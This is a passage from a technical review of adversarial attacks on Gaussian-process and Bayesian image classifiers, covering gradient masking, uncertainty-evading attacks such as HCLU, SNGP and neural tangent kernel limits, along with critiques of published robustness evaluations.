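The way round the ceiling is to leave the robustmax out of the attack. The latent means are available to anyone with white-box access. Each is a weighted sum of similarities between the image's features h(x) and the inducing points z₁, …, z₁₀₀:

μⱼ(x) = Σₘ αₘⱼ K(h(x), zₘ).

An attacker can run the Carlini–Wagner search on the margin μᵧ(x) − μⱼ(x) for each wrong class j. This margin doesn't contain β, and it doesn't flatten when the latent functions are many standard deviations apart. The attacker should still check success against the full classifier's label, because with ten classes and unequal variances, the class with the highest mean is occasionally not the most probable one.

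The means can have flat regions of their own, because the Gaussian kernel fades when the features are far from every inducing point of class j. In that case the attacker can pick a training image x′ from class j and minimise

‖h(x + δ) − h(x′)‖²,

as Tramèr and his co-authors did with class centres. This moves the features towards a place where the hybrid should predict class j, without using the kernel's gradient at all. Several random starts, along with examples transferred from the softmax network, would guard against searches that get stuck.

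With no limit on distance, such an attack should succeed on all 1,000 images, and any failures would mean that the attack needs more work. One could then compare the distances for the two networks over every image. If the 381 digits need changes no larger than the other 619, only the modest difference in average distance is left. If they need much larger changes, the hybrid is more robust than the reported average suggests. One can't tell from the 2017 results which is true.

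### Larger distances and higher entropy

On both datasets, successful attacks usually had to change the input more to fool the hybrid than to fool the plain network. On MNIST, the hybrid also required larger changes than the deeper softmax network, which required larger changes than the plain network. This is the best evidence that the Gaussian process improves robust accuracy. But an attack only gives an upper limit on the smallest change that works. A search slowed by a nearly flat score may cross the decision boundary farther from the original input than necessary, which may account for some of the extra distance.

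The evidence about confidence is stronger. On MNIST, Bradshaw and colleagues measured the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. As the FGSM perturbations grew, the hybrid's entropy increased towards 2.3, including on the examples made for the plain network. Those examples don't depend on the hybrid's gradient, so gradient masking can't explain the hybrid's lower confidence on heavily altered digits. However, these attacks didn't try to keep the hybrid confident, which an attacker can add as a second goal.

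Some of the reported advantage in uncertainty comes from β alone. When β is 0.04, the hybrid's entropy can't fall below about 0.26. The log probability of the correct class also has a lower limit, which affects the tests on unfamiliar digits. Bradshaw and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on Semeion, a set of scanned digits without the usual blank border, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. An even guess over ten classes gives a log probability of −2.3.

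| | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, hybrid | Average log probability, softmax | Average log probability, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 99.3% | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Semeion | 24.9% | 32.0% | −9.61 | −2.84 |
| SVHN | 30.4% | 27.6% | −4.69 | −2.15 |

The softmax network's average on Semeion is lower than the worst score the hybrid could get on a single image. A softmax mixed with a little uniform probability would also have avoided such a low score. The hybrid's −2.15 on SVHN is harder to dismiss, because the hybrid misclassified 72% of those images and would have averaged about −6.6 if it had been fully confident about every image.

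On ordinary photographs the hybrid was much less cautious. With β fixed at 0.001, its average log probability on the CIFAR-10 test set was −1.61, worse than the softmax network's −1.24, although it made slightly fewer errors. Bradshaw and colleagues attribute the worse average to images that it "overconfidently got wrong". Learning β improved the average to −1.09. If the images that this version got right averaged about −0.05, as the attacked ones did, the images it got wrong averaged about −4.7, where the lowest possible value is −5.4. Their features must have been near inducing points of the wrong class.

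### Deep kernel learning and SNGP

The GPDNN belongs to a family usually called deep kernel learning, after 2016 work by Wilson and colleagues. Bradshaw and colleagues describe two main differences from Wilson's classifier. Wilson's turns the latent functions into probabilities with a softmax, while the GPDNN uses the robustmax. Wilson's also sums Gaussian processes that each work on part of the features, which allows many more inducing points, while the GPDNN applies its kernel to all the features together. Bradshaw and colleagues expected their robustness findings to carry over to Wilson's classifier. The failure of the attacks may not carry over, because a softmax likelihood has no β and therefore no ceiling of 9.1.

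Later designs were meant to stop the network from mapping unfamiliar images to features like those of familiar images. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the best known of them, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Spectral normalisation rescales each layer's weight matrix so that the layer can stretch distances by no more than a set factor. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) gives 0.95 as a typical value for this factor.

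In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input. If the correction can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.95, the distance between two inputs after the layer is between 0.05 and 1.95 times what it was before. The lower limit prevents two different images from getting identical features, and the upper limit restricts how far a small change in pixels can move the features. A strict upper limit would help against adversarial attacks, but this one multiplies with each layer, so ten layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.95¹⁰, or about 800. The attention layers in a transformer can stretch distances without bound, so *LoRA-Ensemble* concludes that SNGP's guarantees don't extend to them.

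SNGP also replaces inducing points with random features. As *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets out, it computes

φ(x) = cos(W h(x) + b)

with a fixed random matrix W and random shifts b, and then predicts a Gaussian distribution over the logits with mean Bφ(x). Only the matrix B is learned in this last layer. The variance comes from a Laplace approximation and needs no sampling, so one pass through the network gives both. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, SNGP matches the calibration of an ensemble of several networks at close to the cost of one. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) compares it with the same output layer on a network without spectral normalisation, a design closer to the GPDNN.

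The variance in this formula is the same for every class. By default, SNGP uses it to rescale the logits, which makes the probabilities more even as the variance grows but leaves their order unchanged. The predicted label is therefore the class with the largest entry in Bφ(x), and the variance does not affect robust accuracy, as in a two-class Gaussian-process classifier. SNGP is also simpler to attack than the GPDNN, because the attacker can use the mean logits directly.

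White-box attacks on the labels of SNGP or deep-kernel classifiers are hard to find for the years 2024 to 2026. *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2022) ran PGD on both kinds of model, but to raise their confidence on images from outside the training classes. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) applied FGSM to a version of SNGP that predicts wear in machine bearings. The model's predictions remained stable up to ε = 1, and its variance hardly grew. This result is weak evidence about classifiers, because FGSM is a single-step attack and the model outputs a number rather than a class. The steady variance is also odd for a model meant to be less certain about inputs far from its training data, unless the perturbation barely changed the features.

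The closest thorough test from these years is of Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on the network's weights. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined earlier claims that such networks resist attack in *Attacking Bayes*. One network, whose weights came from a slow but accurate sampling method, had a reported accuracy of 97% on MNIST under PGD. After they corrected the attack, its accuracy fell to 2.2%.

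The original attack had two faults. Very large logits made the gradient zero for many images, and the code applied the softmax twice. The second softmax receives probabilities instead of logits, so with ten classes its highest output is only 23%, and gradients must also pass through the first softmax, which is flat wherever the network is confident. Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods, three of which they also used on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 8/255, the CIFAR-10 networks kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy under PGD, about the same as an ordinary network. None of them had a Gaussian-process layer, so the result doesn't settle how robust the GPDNN is. But the 2017 attack on the GPDNN had a similar weakness, because it also relied on saturated probabilities.

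## Attacks that keep a Gaussian process confident and certain

A defender could use a Gaussian process's variance to detect an attack, even though the variance doesn't determine the label. If an attack moves an input away from the training data, the latent mean should shrink and the variance should rise. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues tested this in *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) on Gaussian-process classifiers that compare raw inputs, without a neural network. A year later, the same group designed an attack that makes such a classifier wrong, confident and certain at the same time.

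### What ordinary attacks do to the mean and variance

Grosse and colleagues used four two-class problems: the MNIST digits 1 and 9, the digits 3 and 8, the Spambase emails, and 439,563 PDF files described by 1,223 binary features, some of them malicious. Some attacks followed the Gaussian process's own gradient. Others came from support vector machines and neural networks, including a network trained to imitate a Gaussian-process model. The detector rejected any input whose latent mean or variance fell outside the 95% interval for ordinary test data. These are the results for the digits 1 and 9:

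| Attack | Rejected | Labelled correctly, ignoring rejection | Average size of the latent mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 99.6% | 3.5 |
| FGSM on the Gaussian process, ε = 0.01 | 4.2% | 100% | 3.6 |
| FGSM on the Gaussian process, ε = 0.2 | 32.0% | 51.0% | 5.3 |
| FGSM on the Gaussian process, ε = 0.3 | 82.2% | 51.0% | 7.6 |
| FGSM on the Gaussian process, ε = 0.4 | 100% | 51.0% | 9.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 on the imitating network | 0.0% | 56.6% | 0.2 |

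(The paper's text calls the figures in the last column means, although a caption calls them variances.)

The detector caught FGSM reliably only at very large budgets. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.4 is an L2 change of 11.2, more than the typical distance of about 9 to a digit with another label. The FGSM attack also appears to contain an error. As printed, it always moves the input in the direction that raises the latent mean, whatever the input's class. This turns digits of one class into the other but pushes digits of the second class deeper into their own. That would explain why accuracy stuck at 51.0% and the latent mean grew. If so, about half of the rejected digits at ε = 0.4 were not adversarial examples.

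The Carlini–Wagner examples brought accuracy close to guessing, and the detector rejected none of them, although it rejected 8.9% of unaltered digits. But the classifier was not confident in these mistakes, since a latent mean of 0.2 gives the favoured class a probability of at most 58%. The detector probably missed them because the latent mean is positive for one digit and negative for the other, so an interval that covers both also contains zero. A rule that rejected latent means close to zero would have done better.

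Grosse and colleagues suggested that L2 attacks also succeed because the Gaussian kernel itself depends on L2 distance. An attack that keeps the L2 change small also keeps the kernel similarities, and therefore the variance, close to their original values. In the follow-up *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes found that changing the classifier's curvature to resist one attack lets a different attack, or one using a different norm, succeed.

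On the digits 3 and 8, FGSM at ε = 0.4 also lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance, but the detector rejected nothing. The average latent mean of unaltered digits was only about 10⁻⁸, which gives both classes a probability of almost exactly 50%. If that figure is right, the classifier's confidence was already about as low as it could be before the attack. The likely cause is a length scale so short that even unaltered test digits counted as far from every training example.

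*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018) repeated the study with a new detector. The Gaussian process was usually less confident when it was wrong, but it was about as confident in its mistakes on attacked inputs as in its ordinary mistakes. On spam, it was often more confident in its mistakes on attacked inputs. Variance did not separate right labels from wrong ones. It mostly grew with the size of the change to the input, but the L2 attack lowered it on three datasets and was not run on the fourth, the PDF files.

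The new detector's limits were the fourth-highest and fourth-lowest values of the mean and of the variance among held-out inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. If a rejected attack counts as correct, accuracy was generally above 90%. It was lower for the L2 attack on the digits 1 and 9, and about 36% for some FGSM attacks on spam. This measure overstates the detector's contribution because it includes attacked inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly anyway. In 2017 those had been the great majority for many of the weaker attacks.

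### The attack as an optimisation problem

An ordinary attack looks for a nearby input that the classifier labels wrongly. The detection rate measures how often that input falls outside the region the detector accepts. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for a wrongly labeled input inside that region, and a high detection rate on ordinary attacks is no evidence that no such input exists. The near-perfect detector that Uesato and his co-authors tested caught nothing once the attack took the detector into account.

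The group's 2018 attack, called high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU), writes both requirements into the search:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to

p(x + δ) > 0.95 and v(x + δ) ≤ v(x),

where p is the probability of the wrong class and v is the latent variance. The classifier must be at least 95% confident in the wrong label and no less certain than it was about the original input. If p comes from the cumulative normal curve, the latent mean must lie more than 1.64·√(1+v) beyond the boundary. That is 1.64 when the variance is 0 and 3.3 when it is 3, so a low variance also makes the confidence requirement easier to meet.

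A Gaussian process gives the attacker exact formulas for everything in this problem. For the simpler regression formulas, the gradients are

∇μ(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ∇K(x, xᵢ), with a = (K + λI)⁻¹ y

∇v(x) = −2 Σᵢ bᵢ(x) ∇K(x, xᵢ), with b(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

With a Gaussian kernel, both change smoothly as the input moves. A standard solver can therefore predict how a small step will affect the confidence and the variance, and choose steps that satisfy both conditions. At a solution where no feature has reached a limit of its range,

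δ = s·∇p − t·∇v

for some s and t that are zero or positive, with both gradients taken at x + δ. The perturbation combines the direction that raises the wrong class's probability fastest with the one that lowers the variance fastest.

Bayesian neural networks are harder to attack this way because they estimate uncertainty by sampling many sets of weights, which produces measures that the 2018 paper calls "highly non-smooth". The group therefore optimised its attacks against a Gaussian process and then tested them on the Bayesian network. A Gaussian process's smoothness should keep its predictions stable, but it also makes its uncertainty easy to manipulate.

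The variance condition can even help an attack that would otherwise move in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with centres at 0 and 4, PGD started at −1 and moved left to −4.5, away from both centres. If we treat that example as a noise-free Gaussian process with σ = 2, the variance rises from 0.22 to 0.99 along the way, so the variance condition rules out the endpoint. The only misclassified inputs that meet the condition are on the right, near the centre at 4. Biggio and his co-authors added their mimicry term for the same purpose.

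### How large the changes are

HCLU succeeded on every input it was tried on, except for the digits 3 and 8, where it succeeded on 93%.

| | 1 and 9 | 3 and 8 | PDF files | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success against the Gaussian process | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Average change, reported as an L2 norm | 47.4 | 23.4 | 39.5 | 0.64 |
| Largest L2 change possible if features stay between 0 and 1 | 28 | 28 | 35 | 7.5 |

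Two of the reported averages are larger than any change that keeps the features within their normal range. The averages may be squared distances, in which case the L2 changes would be roughly 6.9 for the digits 1 and 9, 4.8 for 3 and 8, and 6.3 for the PDF files. Or the attack may have pushed features outside their normal range, which the optimisation problem as written permits. Even 6.9 is a large change, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.25 and about three-quarters of the typical distance to a digit with another label.

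The 2018 paper describes the altered digits as visually similar to the originals and as resembling the original class rather than the target. However, the HCLU digits it shows are those with the smallest change for each starting class, so the changes are probably easier to see in a typical example. The study did not test the digits on human viewers. In the PDF experiments, the optimisation does not keep binary features at 0 or 1, so an altered input may not correspond to any real file.

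The detector may still be useful if evading it takes a larger change. Requiring an attack to evade the detector as well as change the label can never reduce the smallest successful change, and may increase it greatly. In the two-centre example, moving right from −1 changes the label after 3 units, but the variance returns to its original level only after about 3.9.

The group tested this by dropping the variance condition and keeping the 95% confidence requirement. On three datasets the average size changed by no more than 1. That is a small change where the average was 47.4 or 39.5, but on spam the average was only 0.64. The size did change on the digits 3 and 8, but the paper doesn't give the amount. The variance often rose without the condition, so the condition did affect which examples the attack found.

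This comparison doesn't measure how much harder an attack becomes when it must also keep the classifier confident. Measuring the detector's full effect would require comparing HCLU with an attack that only changes the label. The detector could raise robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of, say, 1 in L2 even if HCLU always succeeds at 7. Other work uses proofs instead of attacks. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* proves limits on the ability of certain attacks to produce a confident mistake, and Blaas and colleagues bound the class probabilities near an input.

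The paper also doesn't report how many HCLU examples its detector rejects. The detector has upper and lower limits for both quantities, while HCLU sets only one limit on each, so the detector could reject some examples for being unusually confident. An attacker could easily add the missing limits to the optimization problem.

### Transfer to a Bayesian neural network

The HCLU examples also fooled models that the attack had never used. The Bayesian network normally labels 98.8% of the digits 1 and 9 correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 5% on the HCLU versions. On the other HCLU examples, its accuracy was about 5% for PDF files, 20% for the digits 3 and 8, and 10% for spam. An ordinary neural network did no better, with about 1% accuracy on the digits 1 and 9 and on the PDF files.

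The Bayesian network was confident in many of these mistakes, and unsure about some HCLU examples that it labelled correctly. For comparison, the group made examples with the Carlini–Wagner attack on an ordinary network, setting κ to 20 to aim for high confidence. On these, the Bayesian network's confidence was still low when it was wrong and high when it was right. Raising κ as far as 80 had no consistent effect on the Gaussian process's confidence or accuracy. High confidence therefore transferred to the Bayesian models from a Gaussian process but not from a softmax network.

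This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't match the two attacks by the size of their changes, and a larger change is more likely to cross the decision boundaries of several models at once. Even so, the result counts against the hope that noisy uncertainty estimates will protect a Bayesian network, because the attacker never needed the network's gradients.

### The public implementation

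The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences, includes HCLU. Its version of the attack works only on Gaussian-process classifiers built with the GPy software package, which handle only two classes. One setting fixes the required confidence, 0.95 by default. Another, *unc_increase*, caps the variance at a multiple of its original value.

The default for *unc_increase* is 100, not 1. Since the posterior variance can't exceed the prior variance, the condition has no effect at the default unless the original input's variance was below 1% of the prior. Tests of a variance detector with the default settings therefore mostly use an attack that ignores variance.

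An example notebook for the toolbox, *Gaussian Process Classification with GPy*, shows the consequences on 100 points arranged in two crescents. With the default variance setting, some attacks move points away from the data instead of into the other class. Many PGD attempts fail for the same reason. Setting *unc_increase* to 0.9 keeps the altered points closer to the training data.

The restriction to two classes comes from the software. With ten latent functions, an attacker could choose a target class and place the same conditions on its probability and variance. In a GPDNN, the gradients would also pass through the convolutional network. Bradshaw and colleagues did not try this attack on their GPDNN, whose entropy rose under FGSM.

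### Attacks on uncertainty in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks on uncertainty have mostly targeted other Bayesian models. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) used the entropy of a Bayesian neural network to separate MNIST digits from notMNIST, a set of letters. Attacks at ε = 0.5 raised the entropy of the digits so much that the network could barely separate the two sets. If that is an L∞ budget, it is large enough to turn any image grey. But a second attack, which targeted the whole predicted distribution, shifted the uncertainty considerably even with small changes.

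Adversarial training may not be enough to prevent this. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), attacks on entropy degraded an adversarially trained model that had looked robust to standard attacks. However, *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) tested published robust models and argues that adversarial training also protects their uncertainty estimates against common attacks.

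Attacks that aren't designed to change a model's uncertainty can still raise or lower it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tested PGD, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At a budget of 1/255, all three made CLIP less accurate and more certain, as measured by entropy, on most of 16 datasets. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found that attacked classifiers tended to be confidently wrong after ordinary supervised training, but less so after reinforcement learning. FGSM and PGD instead raised the uncertainty of a landmine classifier in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025). A detector that rejects uncertain inputs could therefore catch the attacks in the landmine study but would tend to accept those on CLIP.

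An attacker who can alter the training data can also manipulate uncertainty in advance. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) raised or lowered the posterior variance of a regression coefficient by deleting and duplicating training records. Gaussian processes may have a similar weakness. With a fixed kernel and noise level, their variance formula depends on the training inputs but not their labels, so adding correctly labelled examples near a planned attack input would make the classifier more certain there.

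## Infinitely wide networks treated as Gaussian processes

In the classifiers described so far, a person chose the kernel and set or tuned its length scale. A kernel can also come from a neural network's architecture. As a network with random weights gets wider, its outputs approach a Gaussian process. Researchers can compute that process's kernel without building the network, then compare a finite network with an infinitely wide version that has the same sequence of layers.

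### From random weights to a kernel

Take a network with one hidden layer of H units,

f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x),

where φ is the activation function and every weight is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The output is a sum of H independent terms with the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as H grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero and its kernel is

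K(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)],

an average over the random weights w. For ReLU units the average has a simple form,

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π,

where θ is the angle between the two inputs.

*Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Processes* (Waegemans, 2021), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, describes how this extends to networks with more layers. Each layer's kernel follows from the kernel of the layer below. In a convolutional network, the number of channels goes to infinity, and the kernel compares two images at matching positions.

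This kernel depends on the angle between two image vectors and their lengths, not just the distance between them as a Gaussian kernel does. For two images of equal length, the one-layer ReLU kernel falls to 0.88 of its maximum at 30° and 0.32 at 90°, the widest angle possible when no pixel is negative. The kernel also grows with the length of the image vectors, so the posterior doesn't return to a fixed prior far from the data, and its variance keeps growing. Kernel values don't underflow either, which removes one cause of gradient masking in Gaussian kernels.

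Conditioning this Gaussian process on training data corresponds to Bayesian inference over the weights of an infinitely wide network. Training the network by gradient descent leads to a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

where w now stands for all the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In a very wide network it hardly changes during training, so a network trained to convergence on the square loss behaves like kernel regression with Θ, apart from a random term left over from the initial weights. For the one-layer ReLU network and inputs of length 1,

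Θ(x, x′) = (sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/2π.

Near θ = 0, Θ decreases linearly with the angle, so it has a kink there like the Laplacian kernel, while K is flat like the Gaussian kernel. At 10°, K is 1.5% below its maximum and Θ is 4.2% below its maximum.

### One architecture at finite and infinite width

Waegemans used a network with seven convolutional layers and a fully connected output layer. He compared its Gaussian process with finite versions that had 16, 32, 64 or 128 channels per layer, and with the older network LeNet-5 and logistic regression. The Gaussian process was too slow for all of MNIST, so he used two subsets, one with only the digits 3 and 8 and the other with 1,000 training images of each of the ten digits.

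The Gaussian process performed regression on labels of −1 and +1, one latent function per digit. Waegemans turned each mean and variance into the probability that the latent function is positive, then rescaled the ten probabilities to add up to one. This gave him a cross-entropy loss that FGSM could attack in the same way as a network's. These are the accuracies he reports, some only as a range:

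| Classifier | 3 and 8, no attack | 3 and 8, ε = 0.1 | 3 and 8, ε = 0.4 | Ten digits, no attack | Ten digits, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 99.8% | above 90% | 0.05% (one digit) | 98.2% | above 80% |
| 16 channels | 99.9% | 81.2% | 37.7% | 98.2% | below 60% |
| 32 channels | 99.7% | above 90% | 25.7% | 97.8% | below 60% |
| 64 channels | 99.8% | 54.0% | near 0% | 98.3% | below 60% |
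| LeNet-5 | 99.5% | 38.2% | near 0% | 98.0% | below 60% |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 29.2% | near 0% | 91.6% | below 60% |

On ten digits, the Gaussian process did clearly better than the finite networks at ε = 0.1 and 0.15. The gap narrowed when Waegemans trained the finite networks on the full MNIST training set. They were then only slightly behind the Gaussian process up to ε = 0.2, and those with 16 and 64 channels were ahead of it at larger ε.

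On the digits 3 and 8, gradient masking favoured the finite networks. At ε = 0.4 the 16-channel network classified 747 of 1,984 digits correctly, but its gradient was exactly zero for 714 test digits, so FGSM left them unchanged. The 32-channel network had 417 such digits and the Gaussian process had one. The finite networks' high accuracies at ε = 0.4 are therefore almost no evidence of robustness, and the Gaussian process's low accuracy there doesn't count against it.

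Waegemans found no sign that wider networks behave more like the Gaussian process. At ε = 0.1 on the digits 3 and 8, the accuracy of the three finite networks ranged from 54% to above 90%, with no consistent trend by width. Differences this large between similar networks make it hard to attribute the Gaussian process's lead to infinite width. The models were also fitted differently. The finite networks learned by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss and stopped when validation loss no longer improved, while the Gaussian process averaged over all weights that fit the labels under a square loss.

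The larger problem is that FGSM gives only an upper limit on each classifier's robust accuracy, so it can't rank two classifiers whose true figures may lie far below those limits. In a study of Bayesian neural networks, for example, Feng and colleagues fitted the same four-layer convolutional network to MNIST in five ways, four Bayesian and one ordinary. Under FGSM at ε = 0.3, accuracy ranged from 2.6% to 41.9%. PGD at the same budget reduced all five to between 0.5% and 1.1%. The 39-point gap under FGSM had reflected almost no difference in robustness at that budget, and Waegemans's gap on ten digits may be no more meaningful.

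Waegemans did not try an iterative attack or a transfer attack. The Gaussian process took almost a thousand times as long per image as the 16-channel network, and he chose FGSM partly because it needs only a single gradient to produce adversarial examples for every ε. A transfer test would have needed no further gradients, because he could have run the Gaussian process on the FGSM examples he already had for finite networks with the same layers.

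### Why averaging might cancel the gradient

A theorem in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect such Gaussian processes to resist gradient attacks. It applies to a Bayesian neural network in an idealised limit, where the network is wide enough to represent any function it needs and has been trained to convergence on unlimited data. Bayesian inference is exact, and the prior over the weights is uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the data lie on a mostly smooth surface in pixel space, called the data manifold, which may have far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

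1. In this limit every network in the posterior has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss is therefore constant along the manifold, and its gradient has no component in those directions.
2. If the manifold filled the whole space around an image, the gradient there would be zero. Any gradient that remains must point at right angles to the manifold, into regions with no data.
3. For every network with such a gradient at a given image, another network gives the same outputs on the whole manifold and has the opposite gradient at that image. One can construct it by adding a function that is zero on the manifold and reverses the slope away from it.
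4. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they get equal posterior weight. Their gradients cancel in the average.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on images in which one corner pixel is always black. The weight on that pixel never affects the training loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value w. An attacker who brightens the pixel by ε then shifts the score by wε. A Bayesian posterior gives w and −w equal probability, so the average score doesn't depend on the pixel.

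Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone, because the existence of an opposite network for each network doesn't guarantee that the two sets have equal weight in the posterior. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier work. It proves the cancellation for infinitely wide networks using the Gaussian-process limit, with the extra assumption that the manifold is a flat subspace. Carbone and colleagues had already applied their theorem to Gaussian processes and said that it supported earlier observations of the robustness of Gaussian processes.

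### Robustness or masking

A vanishing average gradient is compatible with either. In the corner-pixel example the average classifier is robust to changes in that pixel. A Gaussian kernel gives a similar result when all the training data lie in a flat subspace. Moving an input a distance t away from the subspace, at right angles, multiplies its similarity to every training example by

exp(−t²/2σ²).

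All the scores shrink by the same factor, so the label never changes. The gradient is zero here because no adversarial example exists in that direction.

But the theorem describes only the slope at points on the manifold, so a classifier can satisfy its conclusion and still be vulnerable. For example, if the score is 1 − 4t² at distance t from the manifold, its slope at t = 0 is zero and FGSM fails, but the label changes at t = 0.5. PGD with a random start at t = 0.1, where the slope is −0.8, follows the slope to that boundary.

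Experiments by Carbone and colleagues suggest masking. They attacked 500 test images at ε = 0.1, using 250 networks drawn from the posterior to compute each gradient. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from the posterior slowly but accurately, and variational inference is a faster approximation. As a control, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

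| Dataset and inference method | Random changes | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random changes lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues take this as confirmation that the vanishing gradient makes FGSM and PGD ineffective. It does show that the attacks were ineffective, but also that they missed adversarial examples. The first network's robust accuracy was at most 85%, regardless of its accuracy under PGD. PGD also lowered accuracy less than FGSM in three rows, which is another standard warning sign.

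Carbone and colleagues also found that the average gradient shrank as they included more networks from the posterior. That fits the theorem, but averaging any set of partly random gradients has the same effect. They acknowledge that a tiny gradient can still guide FGSM, and that no rigorous test shows how close a real network is to the limit.

### The re-evaluation of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these experiments and found that, besides the doubled softmax and the very large logits that made many gradients zero, the attack averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of its sampled networks and picks the most probable class, so an attacker should instead raise the loss of the average prediction.

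The difference matters when the sampled networks disagree. Suppose that two of three networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the third gives it one in a million. The average loss is 4.7, which looks like a successful attack, but the average probability is 0.6, so the classifier is still right. Lowering the third network's probability further would raise the average loss without changing the label. The two gradients can differ in a finite network, but they are the same in the theorem's limit because all the networks agree on the manifold.

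Feng and colleagues repaired the attack by removing the second softmax, attacking the average prediction and dividing the logits by 100 while computing gradients. They then tested the resulting images on the original, unscaled networks. On MNIST, the network fitted by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had 11.6% accuracy under FGSM and 2.2% under PGD. The variational network had 51.5% accuracy under FGSM and 0.07% under PGD.

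Feng and colleagues report these figures next to the original 97.0% and 93.8%, but the attack budgets appear to differ. Carbone and colleagues attacked at ε = 0.1, while the re-evaluation's appendix gives ε = 0.3. Some of the drop from 97.0% to 2.2% therefore probably comes from the larger budget, but the paper doesn't show how much. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with ordinary networks, which did about as badly at the standard budgets. At smaller budgets, the results varied widely with the random seed and training settings, but Bayesian networks showed no marked advantage.

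They found similar faults in other evaluations. One defence added a penalty during training to make a Bayesian network robust. Its evaluation attacked a single randomly drawn network instead of the average, and used a PGD step size of at least 10,000 when the budget was 0.16. Correcting the evaluation lowered accuracy from 11.4% to 4.2%. A 2018 study had reported that a Bayesian network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Its code had accidentally clipped the noisy images used for comparison until they looked nearly alike. After corrections, uncertainty detected adversarial pictures no better than chance.

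Feng and colleagues also tested detection on their own networks. Their attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to change the label and 40 more to lower the uncertainty. They mixed clean and attacked images equally, rejected the most uncertain ones, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over many rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, a random one 50% and the worst possible one 12.5%. On MNIST, the three approximate methods scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2%, which is better than chance, although the paper describes all the methods as failing. On Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 41.3%. More accurate inference may therefore preserve some useful uncertainty under this attack, but it didn't stop the attack from changing the predicted labels.

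None of this refutes the theorem. Feng and colleagues say they don't contest it, but they dispute that it explains the measured robustness of finite networks. Bortolussi and colleagues report that Bayesian networks also resisted attacks that use no gradients, which would be better evidence against gradient masking. But such attacks can fail because of their own limitations, and Feng and colleagues broke comparable networks with ordinary PGD.

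Their results also leave open how robust an infinitely wide network is. Gaussian process regression has an exact formula for the posterior mean, so an attacker doesn't need to average over sampled networks and can't make a mistake in doing so. Waegemans's probabilities can still saturate, but an attacker could avoid that by attacking the posterior means directly.

### Attacks through the tangent kernel

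The neural tangent kernel allows a similar attack on a network trained by gradient descent. Let X be the training images and Y their labels. Leaving out the random initial term, the infinitely wide network predicts

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y,

and a small perturbation δ changes this by approximately

[∇ₓΘ(x, X) · δ] Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

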